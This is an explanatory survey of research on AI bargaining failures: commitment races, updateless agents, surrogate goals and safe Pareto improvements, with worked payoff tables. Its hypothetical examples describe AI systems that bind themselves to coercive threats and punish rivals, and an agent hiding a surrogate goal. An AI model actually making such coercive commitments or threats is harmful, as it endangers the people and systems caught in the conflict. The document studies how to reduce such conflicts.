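In most of these models, the rules set when the players commit. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), asked what happens when AI systems can choose how much to learn about each other before they commit. In a commitment race, each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done.

His argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, which choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. They are "bullies" because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. Each therefore wants to commit early, even though that leaves little time to think or to learn about the others.

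An agent commits "early" here if it commits before learning what its rival has committed to, because it yields to any commitments it knows about when it chooses. An agent built years after its rival can therefore still commit first in this sense, if it does so before finding out or working out what the rival has done.

Kokotajlo gives an example of how this could go wrong, in which two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying but define it slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Suppose each could gain at most 10, but every unit the first system takes beyond 5 reduces the second's gain by 2. The Nash solution gives the first system 5 and the second 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky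 solution gives each about 6.7. If each system has bound itself to the standard that favours it, the first insists on 6.7 and the second on 10. They cannot both get what they demand, and each regards the other as a bully that it must fight.

One objection is that no capable system would be foolish enough to commit too early. Kokotajlo replied that agents have an incentive to commit before they are wise enough to do it well. Another objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answered that an AI system may find it much easier to bind itself, since it can alter its own code, and that some systems may be hard to retaliate against or have little reputation to protect. He described his claims as strong but weakly held, and said he wasn't certain that the problem was a big one.

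The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gave a plainer example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of the same resource, and each can verify the other's move only after a delay. Letting each system withdraw its demand if the two conflict may not help, because a system known to withdraw gives the other a reason to demand more.

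Only part of the case for commitment races has been proved. Theorems show that an agent can gain by visibly binding itself first, and that in some models both sides will make incompatible commitments. Nobody has proved that agents that can choose when to commit would generally do so too soon, since they also gain by learning more first. Whether future AI systems will be consequentialists in Kokotajlo's narrow sense is an open empirical question.

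### Updateless agents and the cost of learning

Kokotajlo thought the race would be especially dangerous among agents that can make themselves updateless. An ordinary commitment fixes a response to one kind of situation, but an agent that becomes updateless fixes its responses to all later situations at once, because from then on it does whatever looked best from its standpoint at the time of the change. It might refuse a blackmailer, keep a promise and refuse to swerve in Chicken without a separate commitment to any of these. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise treats a resolution to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment in itself.

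It matters when an agent becomes updateless. Suppose a driver learns on Monday that its rival has locked its wheel, and becomes updateless on Tuesday. By then it already knows about the rival's commitment, so it swerves and gets 1. If it had become updateless on Sunday, when it thought the rival would probably adapt to whatever it did, it would have settled on daring. So an agent has a reason to become updateless before it learns much about others, although its policy from then on will be based on what little it knew.

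Learning about another agent can therefore seem harmful. If a driver is known to look at its rival's wheel and respond, the rival gains by locking its own wheel, and the driver gets 1. If the driver is known to dare regardless of what it sees, a rival that does respond will swerve, and the driver gets 5. The driver gets 4 less in the first case because its rival can predict how it will use what it learns, even though everything it learns is true. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither gains by showing off a locked wheel, but this doesn't settle the matter because they are back in the game where neither sees the other's choice.

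Kokotajlo thought the pressure to commit quickly would be greatest where agents never communicate and each bargains by working out how the other thinks. Bluffing is then impossible, and thinking longer may give an agent a reason to yield. He also wrote that he had once resolved to be updateless and was now glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself to it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an updateless agent need not fear information. It responds to each fact in the way its earlier self would have wanted, so it can learn that a rival has locked its wheel and still refuse to swerve. Martín Soto, a critic of updatelessness, agreed that the agent can safely learn anything, but he thought the difficulty was deciding in advance which facts its actions should depend on. Making them depend on more facts lets the agent adapt to more situations but also gives others more ways to exploit it.

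### Would capable reasoners race?

Yudkowsky's broader reply was that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to someone who seems committed. A better reasoner would give in just rarely enough that an unfair demand doesn't benefit whoever makes it. In Chicken, this means swerving slightly less than six times in seven when the other driver has locked its wheel. That driver then averages slightly less than 3, which is what it would have got if neither had dared, so it gains nothing by committing first. Yudkowsky expected some correct version of this reasoning to apply to all such cases, but acknowledged that he couldn't derive it from first principles. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, doubted that there was a good solution even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's rule for one game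 into a general theory.

Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably handle these situations well, but he worried about the AI systems people will actually build. Experts asked today how a rational agent decides would probably describe causal or evidential decision theory or Nash equilibrium, all of which he considered consequentialist in his sense. A system might be built on one of these ideas or pick them up while it is still immature, and by the time it can change itself, it may already be caught in a race to make commitments. He was still optimistic overall, because aggressive commitments work only if most others yield to them, and because human societies mostly function even though people are bad at this kind of reasoning.

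Yudkowsky's rule can't deter a driver that has already locked its wheel in the hope of meeting pushovers, just as it can't deter any other unresponsive threatener. The early commitment may still have been a good bet when the driver made it.

Soto argued that updateless agents can fail to coordinate for this reason. Suppose two updateless drivers settle their policies before they know anything about each other. Each can be stubborn and dare whatever happens, or be responsive and act on what it sees. Two responsive drivers both swerve. The payoffs are the same as before, so a driver settles on daring if it thinks there is less than a 1 in 6 chance that the other is stubborn. If each puts that chance at 10 per cent, both settle on daring. When they meet, each can see that the other won't yield, but neither changes its policy, and they crash. If both had put the chance at 30 per cent, both would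 have been responsive and got 3 each. If one had put it at 10 per cent and the other at 30, the first would have got 5 and the second 1.

More intelligence doesn't obviously remove the problem, because each agent's starting beliefs also determine how far it lets later reasoning affect what it does. Fairness raises the same difficulty, since an agent can use Yudkowsky's method to discourage demands above what it considers fair, but another agent can punish it for having that standard, to push it towards a different one. Yudkowsky thought that sufficiently smart agents would refuse to reward such tactics. Soto didn't dispute that they could refuse, but he saw no convincing reason to expect that most of them would, or that they would settle on compatible standards. The Chicken example proves that updateless agents can collide. How often capable ones would do so depends on how similar their starting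 beliefs are, and Yudkowsky and Soto have only conjectures about that.

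## Formal models of surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are meant to make conflicts less harmful when agents make incompatible commitments, which may happen even if they reason well. A surrogate goal is an added goal that an agent defends as strongly as a real one, but that its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, does not care about. Others can then aim their threats at the surrogate goal. If the agent refuses their demands, carrying out the threat hurts the threatener as much as usual but does not harm the principal.

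*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose business is run by an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob could tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. Bob may still lose the market, but he no longer risks the advertisements.

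In the threat game, if the target refuses a threatener that has bound itself, the threatener gets −2 and the target gets −10. With a surrogate goal, the same refusal gives the threatener −2 and the target 0. The target's agent must still choose as if refusing would lose it 10. If it refuses with probability *p*, the threatener averages 5 − 7*p*, as before, while the target's average rises from −5 − 5*p* to −5 + 5*p*.

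| Chance that the target refuses | Threatener's average | Target's average without a surrogate | Target's average with a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| 50 per cent | 1.5 | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| 70 per cent | 0.1 | −8.5 | −1.5 |
| 100 per cent | −2 | −10 | 0 |

The surrogate saves the target 10 whenever the threatener carries out its threat. But the threatener can still exploit a target that gives in, and that target still loses 5.

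### Origin and design

Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In the post's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from creating a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead.

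Baumann chose something so rare that the new goal would hardly ever affect Alice's other decisions. She could reduce the goal's effect further by caring about spheres only when someone makes them to carry out a threat, but then she would need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary trade.

The surrogate also has to be separate from the real goal. Preventing murder would be a poor surrogate, because Bob could violate both goals at once by killing Alice. Even with a separate surrogate, if Bob wants to make a stronger threat, he might threaten to make the sphere and kill her too. Baumann therefore suggested that Alice should mind larger spheres more, so that Bob could strengthen his threat by threatening to make a bigger one instead.

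Surrogate goals are harder to use when several people share the real goal. If Alice and her relatives each adopt a different surrogate, Bob may prefer to threaten Alice's life, because that threat still puts pressure on the whole family.

Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea but thought it would undermine itself. Once Alice really cares about spheres, she has the same reason to protect that goal as she had to protect her life, so she might add another surrogate or remove the first. Baumann replied that Alice could also care about keeping her new goals. An updateless agent might not need to change its goals, because it would take threats about spheres seriously if that looked like the best policy from the start.

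### Playing through representatives

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) formally modelled safe Pareto improvements, a more general idea than surrogate goals. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how a game is played that leaves every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original game. In the model, principals play through representatives, such as hired negotiators or software agents. Each principal can restrict the actions its representative considers and change the payoffs the representative tries to maximise.

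In the paper's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert or yield it. Payoffs are listed as (Aliceland, Bobbesia).

| | Demand, army | Yield, army | Demand, no army | Yield, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | (−3, −3) | (2, 0) | (5, −5) | (5, −5) |
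| **Yield, army** | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (5, −5) | (5, −5) |
| **Demand, no army** | (−5, 5) | (−5, 5) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| **Yield, no army** | (−5, 5) | (−5, 5) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |

If both countries send armies to demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. If only one has an army, it invades the other.

Each parliament appoints a commission to make the decision and, by default, tells it to do whatever is best for the country. The parliaments trust their commissions but can't estimate how likely war is, so they can't calculate the average payoff of these instructions and look for better ones.

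Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that both parliaments forbid their commissions to raise an army. Each parliament also tells its commission that if both demand the desert unarmed, it should treat the outcome as if it were war, worth −3 to each. A parliament might enforce this by paying its commission according to the changed payoffs. The proof that neither country can lose has three steps, and the first two each rest on an assumption about how representatives play.

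1. **Representatives ignore dominated actions.** An action is strictly dominated if another action is better whatever the other players do. The assumption is that representatives never choose such an action, and that removing it doesn't change how they play the rest of the game. Here, demanding with an army gives a country −3, 2, 5 or 5, depending on what the other country does. Demanding without one gives −5, −5, 1 or 2, and yielding without one gives −5, −5, 0 or 1. By default, then, the commissions choose only between the two actions that involve an army.
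2. **Representatives play games with the same structure alike.** Two games have the same structure if one can be turned into the other by relabelling actions and rescaling each player's payoffs. With armies, the commissions face payoffs of (−3, −3) if both demand, (2, 0) or (0, 2) if only one does, and (1, 1) if neither does. The new instructions give them exactly the same payoffs without armies. A commission will therefore demand the desert unarmed whenever it would otherwise have demanded it with an army.
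3. **The countries can compare their real payoffs.** Each default outcome now has a harmless counterpart.

| Who demands the desert | Real payoffs by default | Real payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (−3, −3) | (1, 1) |
| Only Aliceland | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Only Bobbesia | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Neither | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Each country gains 4 if there would have been a war, and otherwise gets the same as before. If the countries would have played a mixed equilibrium of the default game in which each demands the desert one time in four, the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know any of these probabilities to see that the change is safe.

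Each country's instructions must depend on the other's. If Aliceland gave up its army unconditionally, Bobbesia could send one and get 5. Each parliament therefore tells its commission to follow the new instructions only if the other parliament has issued matching ones, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. A country that departs from the plan then gets at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can reach any safe Pareto improvement in a program equilibrium if default play gives each player at least its security value, which is 0 in this game.

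Both assumptions are fairly weak, but they can fail. A dominated action may become useful if representatives can make commitments of their own or will meet again. People may also play two games with the same payoffs differently because of the actions' names or associations. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating such context as information separate from the game's actions and payoffs. The second assumption would then either not apply where context matters, or apply only if the context could be translated along with the actions.

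### When only one side changes

In the demand game, both countries have to change their instructions, but a target might adopt a surrogate goal without the threatener changing anything. Oesterheld and Conitzer use an example of two robots that share a resource to show that such one-sided improvements are possible. Each robot works on one of two projects. Robot 1 can steal the resource or use it honestly, while Robot 2 can guard it or leave it open. Payoffs are listed as (Robot 1's owner, Robot 2's owner).

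| | Guard, project 1 | Guard, project 2 | Open, project 1 | Open, project 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steal, project 1** | (2, 4) | (1, 1) | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| **Steal, project 2** | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| **Honest, project 1** | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 5) | (3, 2) |
| **Honest, project 2** | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (5, 3) |

Stealing is always better for Robot 1, so Robot 2 guards the resource, but it is still unclear which projects the robots will choose. Robot 1's owner binds his robot to honesty, but has it value the four outcomes in the lower right corner at 2, 1, 1 and 4, the same values it would have given the matching outcomes with theft and guarding.

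Robot 2 then does better by leaving the resource open. Its owner's payoffs in the remaining game are 1 higher than in the matching outcomes with theft, so that game has the same structure as before. The robots therefore choose the same projects as they would by default, and both owners are better off in every case. For example, (2, 4) becomes (3, 5), and (4, 2) becomes (5, 3).

Robot 1's owner might do better still by acting as a leader. If he binds his robot to work honestly on project 2, Robot 2 will join it there, and he gets 5. But the other owner gets only 3, when he might otherwise have had 4. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a player may be bound to resist commitments that clearly leave it worse off, or may want a reputation for doing so. Such a player has no reason to resist a safe Pareto improvement.

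### Finding and choosing an improvement

Safe Pareto improvements can be hard to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has one that follows from their two assumptions is NP-complete, even with two players. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can decide this in polynomial time for every game.

Removing the dominated actions is easy, but it takes time to match each remaining action with an action in the original game so that no outcome becomes worse for anyone. This resembles the problem of finding a copy of one network inside another, which is also NP-complete. The search is manageable when few actions remain, because the time needed grows at most roughly as *m*ˡ, where *m* is the total number of actions and *l* is the number remaining. The search becomes easy in general if principals can use token games, in which otherwise meaningless moves decide what the players do in the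 real game.

A game can also have several improvements, and the players may disagree about which to use. Suppose the countries had another unarmed way to demand the desert, and Aliceland would peacefully annex the desert if both countries used it. Aliceland would prefer the improvement based on this action, and Bobbesia would prefer the original one. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a player can still benefit by accepting whichever improvement the other player asks for, since either one avoids war.

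### Compared with refusing every threat

A target that visibly binds itself to refuse before the threatener commits keeps its payoff of 0 in the threat game. This is better for the target than having a surrogate goal and giving in, where it loses 5. But the threatener can then no longer gain 5, so it has a reason to commit first. Baumann warned that threateners might also punish targets for binding themselves this way. To deter such commitments, they would direct the punishment at something the target really valued.

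A surrogate goal leaves the threatener's prospects unchanged, so it gives them no such reason to race or punish. Baumann suggested adopting one before trying harsher defences, so that any punishment for those defences would target the surrogate goal.

A target that wants to refuse every threat also has to judge its bargaining position, because refusing backfires if the threatener has already bound itself. Bob would need to make a similar judgement if he paid Alice to leave him alone, because the right amount depends on what she would otherwise gain. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, a surrogate goal doesn't require Bob to work out whether Alice is likely to make a threat, or whether she should. He is better off with the surrogate goal if his agent would have refused the threat, and no worse off if it would have given in.

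### Surrogates that change the threatener's costs

All this assumes that the threatener loses as much by carrying out a surrogate threat as by carrying out a real one. This may be hard to arrange if, for instance, the real threat is to kill Alice, which is illegal, and the surrogate threat is to make a platinum sphere, which is legal.

Suppose carrying out the surrogate threat costs the threatener only 1 in the threat game, instead of 2. Threats then remain profitable until the target refuses 5/6 of the time, up from 5/7. A target that refuses 80 per cent of the time would have deterred the original threat, but the threatener now gains 0.2 on average by threatening the surrogate. The target loses 1 on average, whereas it would have lost nothing without the surrogate.

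Baumann's remedy is to choose a surrogate whose cost to the threatener changes along with that of the real threat. Burning $100 matches the cost of a $100 advertising campaign much more reliably than making a platinum sphere does, since the price of platinum may change. The Center on Long-Term Risk instead suggests making the target as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally believable real threat that would cost the threatener the same. If the target usually refused real threats that cost the threatener little, it would usually refuse similarly inexpensive surrogate threats too.

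Both remedies depend on knowing what the threats would cost. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, examined what happens if only the threatener knows. Let θ_O and θ_S be the threatener's payoffs from carrying out a threat against the original goal and the surrogate. The threatener chooses the surrogate only if θ_S is greater than θ_O. If the original threat would do harm *T*, and the threatener carries out threats with probability *p*, the surrogate saves the target on average

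*p* · *T* · P(θ_S > θ_O).

The target can increase this saving by choosing a surrogate that is usually cheaper for threateners to attack, but this weakens its bargaining position. If the two sides negotiate a payment *R* from the target to the threatener and the talks fail, the target loses α*T* and the threatener loses α*C*. Here *T* and *C* are the costs to the target and the threatener if the threat is carried out, and α measures how credible the threat is. Baumann uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises (α*T* − *R*)(α*C* + *R*). This product is largest when its two factors are equal, so *R* = α(*T* − *C*)/2. Lowering the threatener's cost by 1 therefore raises the payment by α/2.

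In Baumann's example, θ_O and θ_S are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean of θ_S is higher by μ. The table below assumes a harm of 10, α = 1, and a 20 per cent chance that the threatener carries out its threat.

| μ | Chance that the threatener chooses the surrogate | Harm avoided, on average | Extra payment, on average | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 per cent | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
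| 1 | 76 per cent | 1.52 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 92 per cent | 1.84 | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 98 per cent | 1.97 | 1.50 | 0.46 |

The target can't deflect nearly all threats without paying noticeably more. Of these four surrogates, the one with μ = 1 is best. If the threatener carried out its threats only 2 per cent of the time, all four would leave the target worse off. But if the chance stayed at 20 per cent and the harm were 100 instead of 10, the harm avoided would be ten times as large, and the surrogate with μ = 3 would be best. Surrogate goals therefore look most useful against disastrous threats that are rare, but not too rare.

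### The temptation to resist more

Carrying out a threat against the surrogate goal does not harm the principal, so the principal would prefer its agent to refuse such threats. In the threat game, the principal gets 0 if the agent refuses a surrogate threat and −5 if it gives in. If the threatener expects the principal to make the agent refuse, it has no reason to target the surrogate and will threaten the real goal instead.

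The principal can avoid this by handing the whole decision to an agent that really has the surrogate goal. The agent loses 10 by its own standards if the threatener carries out the threat, so it has no new reason to refuse. A human representative could be in the same position if a contract made her pay depend on the changed payoffs.

This doesn't cover decisions the principal makes before handing over control. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes Oesterheld's example of someone who plans to have an AI manage his resources in 20 years. If he trains his AI systems differently in the meantime because he expects surrogate goals to protect him, others may face a tougher opponent.

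The Center proposes two tests for whether a player's demands have stayed the same. The first compares them with what the player would have demanded if the other side had refused to take part in the safe Pareto improvement. The second compares them with what the player would have demanded if it had known about the refusal before setting its demands. A player that demands 60 per cent whether or not the other side takes part passes the first test, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known about the refusal in advance. Researchers have not settled which test matters.

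### Threateners that ignore or doubt the surrogate

If a threatener doesn't notice the surrogate goal, or doesn't believe in it, it will threaten the real goal. The target's agent will then respond as it would have without a surrogate, so the target is no better or worse off.

Even a threatener that believes in the surrogate may be indifferent between threatening it and threatening the real goal if both threats involve the same loss for the threatener and work equally often. Bob could break this tie by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats against the real goal. Suppose the target in the threat game gives in to surrogate threats 60 per cent of the time and to real threats 59 per cent of the time. The threatener then averages 2.2 from a surrogate threat and 2.13 from a real one. However, the target now responds differently to a threatener that overlooks the surrogate.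 A drop of one percentage point lowers the target's average payoff by only 0.05 per real threat, but a larger drop would lower it more.

A surrogate can't deflect a warning, because the speaker would want to do the harm anyway and gains nothing by aiming at something worthless.

Others may doubt that an agent has a surrogate goal, because the goal is supposed to have almost no effect on ordinary behaviour. Baumann pointed out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that we usually learn what agents care about by watching what they do. Someone who keeps avoiding danger clearly wants to live, but Alice's concern about platinum spheres would hardly ever show. She could prove that she cares by spending resources on preventing spheres, but the surrogate would then interfere with her other goals. Once she has adopted the surrogate, she also has a reason to hide it, because she now wants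 nobody to threaten it.

Baumann thought surrogate goals would work more easily for AI systems. Developers could build in these goals from the start and make them visible to others, or a threatener might be able to check them by running a faithful simulation. Oesterheld and colleagues have tested several ways of giving surrogate goals to language models, but a threatener would still need to verify which goals a particular system had.

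A threatener that slightly doubts a surrogate goal is real may still prefer to threaten it if carrying out that threat would hurt the threatener less. Suppose the target gives in to real threats 60 per cent of the time, which gives the threatener an expected payoff of 2.2. The threatener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the surrogate is fake and that the target will ignore threats against it, so it expects a surrogate threat to work 54 per cent of the time. If carrying out the surrogate threat lowers the threatener's payoff by 2, the expected payoff is about 1.8, and the threatener prefers to threaten the real goal. If carrying it out lowers the payoff by 1, the expected payoff is 2.24, slightly more than for a real threat.

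### A gap in the justification

Oesterheld himself has described a gap in the case for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements. Showing that a change is better than the default doesn't show that it is better than all the player's other options.

In the demand game, suppose Aliceland thinks Bobbesia will yield once it sees Aliceland irrevocably commit to demanding the desert with an army. Aliceland would then get 2 for certain by committing, while the safe Pareto improvement gives it only 1 on average if each country demands the desert one time in four. The proof gives Aliceland no reason to prefer the improvement to this commitment. Similarly, a target that is sure it can visibly refuse before any threatener commits may see little need for a surrogate goal.

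One answer Oesterheld has discussed is to adopt the surrogate goal first and only then decide whether to make other commitments. A target that does this can still bind itself to refuse, and if a threatener has already bound itself too, the conflict harms only the surrogate. The order matters because a principal that sets its demands first, expecting to add a surrogate later, has less to lose from demanding too much.

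Another answer is to look for changes that improve on any strategy the players might have chosen, instead of on one default. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) does this with programs that renegotiate when their demands conflict. Its results assume, roughly, that players don't expect opponents who refuse to renegotiate to bargain harder against players who are willing to renegotiate.

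## Which commitments are enough for a safe improvement

In the desert dispute, the two countries avoided war by changing what their commissions tried to achieve. Each parliament had to convince the other that its commission had the new goals, which outsiders may be unable to check. Showing that goals have changed is even harder when the people in a dispute make the decisions themselves. Promises about visible conduct are easier to enforce, but they don't help in every dispute.

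### Promises that others can check afterwards

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, looked for safe Pareto improvements that need only promises of this kind. Anyone watching the game can tell whether a player kept such a promise, so a court or the fear of a bad reputation can enforce it.

The simplest commitment is a promise not to use certain actions, but this isn't enough in the desert dispute. If both countries gave up their armies but kept their real goals, each would do better by demanding the desert whatever the other did, so both would demand it and each would get 1. This change isn't safe, because a country that would otherwise have been the only one to demand the desert would get 1 instead of 2.

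A token game, whose moves mean nothing in themselves, works as follows:

1. The players agree on a table that lists what they will do in the real game after each possible token outcome. An entry can be a lottery over several outcomes.
2. Each player secretly writes down a token move, and they reveal their moves together.
3. They do what the table prescribes.

An observer must be able to check that neither player changed its token move after seeing the other's, that any lottery was fair, and that both players did what the table prescribed. Sealed papers or cryptography can handle the first two. Nobody has to check why a player chose its token move, so self-interested players can play for themselves.

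In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. If both merely announce a claim, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, each gets −10. They could also claim each other's waters, but that action is dominated, so neither would take it by default. If both did, one with its navy and the other by announcement, they would get 8 and −1. The total of 7 is higher than in any default outcome.

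A lottery that gives one country the 8 two times in three is worth 5 to that country and 2 to the other. With lotteries like this, the countries can build a token game in which every default payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2. A country that would have got 5 still gets 5, while 0 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3.2 and −10 becomes −4. They produce the −4 by tossing a coin between a naval war and joint control. (The paper prints −5.5 for this payoff, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

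The two countries could not simply have agreed on one outcome or lottery if each expected to be the only one to send its navy. Each would have insisted on about 5, but they have at most 7 to share.

### When a token game can help

An outcome is efficient if no player can be made better off without making another worse off. A safe improvement must leave the payoffs of an efficient outcome unchanged. Each player's token payoffs must also equal the original ones multiplied by the same positive number, plus a constant. If two default outcomes with different payoffs are efficient, they determine both numbers for each player, so no payoffs can change.

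With two players and fair lotteries, a token game can therefore always improve a game in which no default outcome is efficient. It can never improve a game in which two or more default outcomes are efficient and have different payoffs. If only one is efficient, whether a token game can help depends on the other outcomes. The desert dispute has three efficient default outcomes, since only war wastes anything, so no token game can improve it. No token game can improve the threat game either, because giving in and making no threat are both efficient. A surrogate goal can still help in the threat game because the agent makes the choice, so the principal's own payoffs don't have to keep their proportions.

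Weaker commitments can be harder to plan. Deciding whether some set of promises to give up actions would be a safe improvement is NP-complete. Even checking one proposed set is as hard as deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. By contrast, a linear program quickly finds a suitable token game with lotteries if one exists. If the game's table can contain only single outcomes, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's method takes polynomial time for any fixed number of players, and somewhat longer than polynomial time when the number isn't fixed.

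Players can do more if they can prove what they would have done by default, because they can then agree to replace each inefficient outcome directly, without worrying about proportions. In the desert dispute, the two countries could agree to divide the desert peacefully if both would have sent armies to demand it, and otherwise to do what they had planned. Sauerberg and Oesterheld showed that such an improvement exists whenever a possible default outcome is inefficient. But such proof is rarely available. Their examples of players who could provide it are one known to copy a public figure's strategy and one known to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper.

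### Chicken with payments

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let players promise payments as well. Their main example is the game of Chicken with an extra action, Concede, for the second driver.

| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves | Second driver concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driver dares | (−9, −9) | (5, 1) | (8, 0) |
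| First driver swerves | (1, 5) | (3, 3) | (8, 0) |

Conceding gives the second driver 0, while swerving gives at least 1, so he or she would never concede by default. But conceding produces a total payoff of 8, and every other outcome produces at most 6. The drivers can share the extra 2 if the first driver promises to pay the second. They agree on a token game in which each writes down "dare" or "swerve", and every payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5.

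| Token moves | Default payoffs | New payoffs | What the drivers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) | They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve |
| Only the first writes "dare" | (5, 1) | (5, 3) | The second concedes and the first pays 3 |
| Only the second writes "dare" | (1, 5) | (3, 5) | The second concedes and the first pays 5 |
| Both write "swerve" | (3, 3) | (4, 4) | The second concedes and the first pays 4 |

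Neither driver has to predict who would dare, because in each row both do at least as well as they would under the default. A driver who is sure the other will yield still gets 5, and one who expects to yield gets 3 instead of 1.

The comparison rests on the two assumptions of the 2021 model, that dominated actions don't matter and that people play games with the same structure the same way. The token game leaves the incentives unchanged. In ordinary Chicken, compared with swerving, daring gives a driver 2 more if the other swerves and 10 less if the other dares. In the token game, it gives 1 more and 5 less. In both games, daring is better only if the chance that the other driver dares is below 1/6. If both drivers play the mixed equilibrium, their average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83 in the token game. If both are overconfident and dare, each loses 2 instead of 9.

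The drivers promise to risk a crash that they could easily avoid, because removing that risk could leave one of them worse off. If they replaced the crash with a peaceful outcome worth 4 to each, writing "dare" would be better for each driver whatever the other wrote. Both would then write it and get 4, so a driver who would otherwise have got 5 could object.

The risk also makes the promise harder to keep. Once both have written "dare", both would like to cancel the agreement and share the 8. If they expected to cancel it, they would no longer have the same reason to hold back. The agreement therefore has to bind them even when both want to be released, so a court that enforces a contract only when a party asks it to wouldn't be enough.

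### Burning money and selling the risk

Without payments, no token game improves Chicken with Concede. The outcome (1, 5) is already efficient, and 1 is neither the first driver's best payoff nor their worst, so the first driver's payoffs can't change at all. The second driver's payoffs could rise only if their −9 from a crash rose too. That can't happen, because the first driver's crash payoff must stay at −9, and the only outcome that gives the first driver −9 also gives the second driver −9.

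The drivers can get around this if they can promise to burn money, meaning to destroy some of their own payoff. After both have written "dare", they crash two times in three, for an average payoff of −5 each, and the first driver then burns 4. That leaves the first driver with −9, as before, and the second with −5. Lotteries that include conceding can raise the second driver's other payoffs in proportion, from 1 to about 2.14 and from 3 to about 3.57. Burning money therefore lets the second driver gain without changing the first driver's incentives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that in two-player games, if ordinary token games offer no improvement that benefits both players, burning money can't create one.

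Payments are much more powerful, because the total payoff is then the only limit on what the players can share. If no default outcome reaches the highest possible total, everyone can receive a bonus. If some do, an improvement requires a player who gets the same payoff in all of those outcomes. That payoff must be the player's highest or lowest, and the player must have at least one other possible payoff. No action has to be dominated. For example, suppose the first driver in ordinary Chicken gets 6 instead of 5 for daring alone. This outcome then has the highest total, 7, and gives the first driver their best payoff. A token game can keep that payoff at 6 and raise the first driver's other payoffs from −9 to −6, from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 3.6, without changing the second driver's payoffs.

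Ordinary symmetric Chicken has no such improvement. Every outcome except a crash has a total payoff of 6, and each driver's payoff differs among them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outsider. If both drivers write "dare", they both swerve instead of crashing, get 3 each, and each pays 12 to whoever holds a certain security. Each ends up with −9, as in a crash, so the incentives are unchanged, but the 24 goes to the holder instead of being destroyed. The drivers sell the security before they play and split the price.

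If the buyer expects the mixed equilibrium, a payment of 24 with probability 1/36 is worth 2/3. Each driver receives 1/3, which raises the average payoff from 2.67 to 3, the same as if they never crashed. Any positive price leaves both drivers better off, so they don't have to estimate any probability. The buyer has to estimate one and may lose money on the bet. The arrangement is the reverse of insurance, since the drivers receive a fixed sum at the start and pay when things go badly.

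Selling the security mustn't change how the drivers play, and this requires three conditions:

- The drivers make no other commitments before the sale. They could otherwise raise the price by binding themselves to play recklessly.
- The buyer, who profits when both write "dare", can't influence them.
- The drivers don't learn the price until they have played, because it could tell them what the buyer expects.

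If nobody is willing to estimate the probabilities, two pairs of drivers can swap securities, so that each pair collects when the other would have crashed. With a willing buyer, an improvement exists in almost every game. The exceptions are games in which every default outcome has the same total payoff and no other outcome has a higher total.

The method would work even in the desert dispute, where the countries would pay the holder 4 each instead of fighting. But it assumes that the players can pay any amount, and that losing money can hurt them exactly as much as the conflict would have. A driver who doesn't have 12 can't make this promise, and a country may regard no payment as equivalent to a war.

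### Comparing games without predicting play

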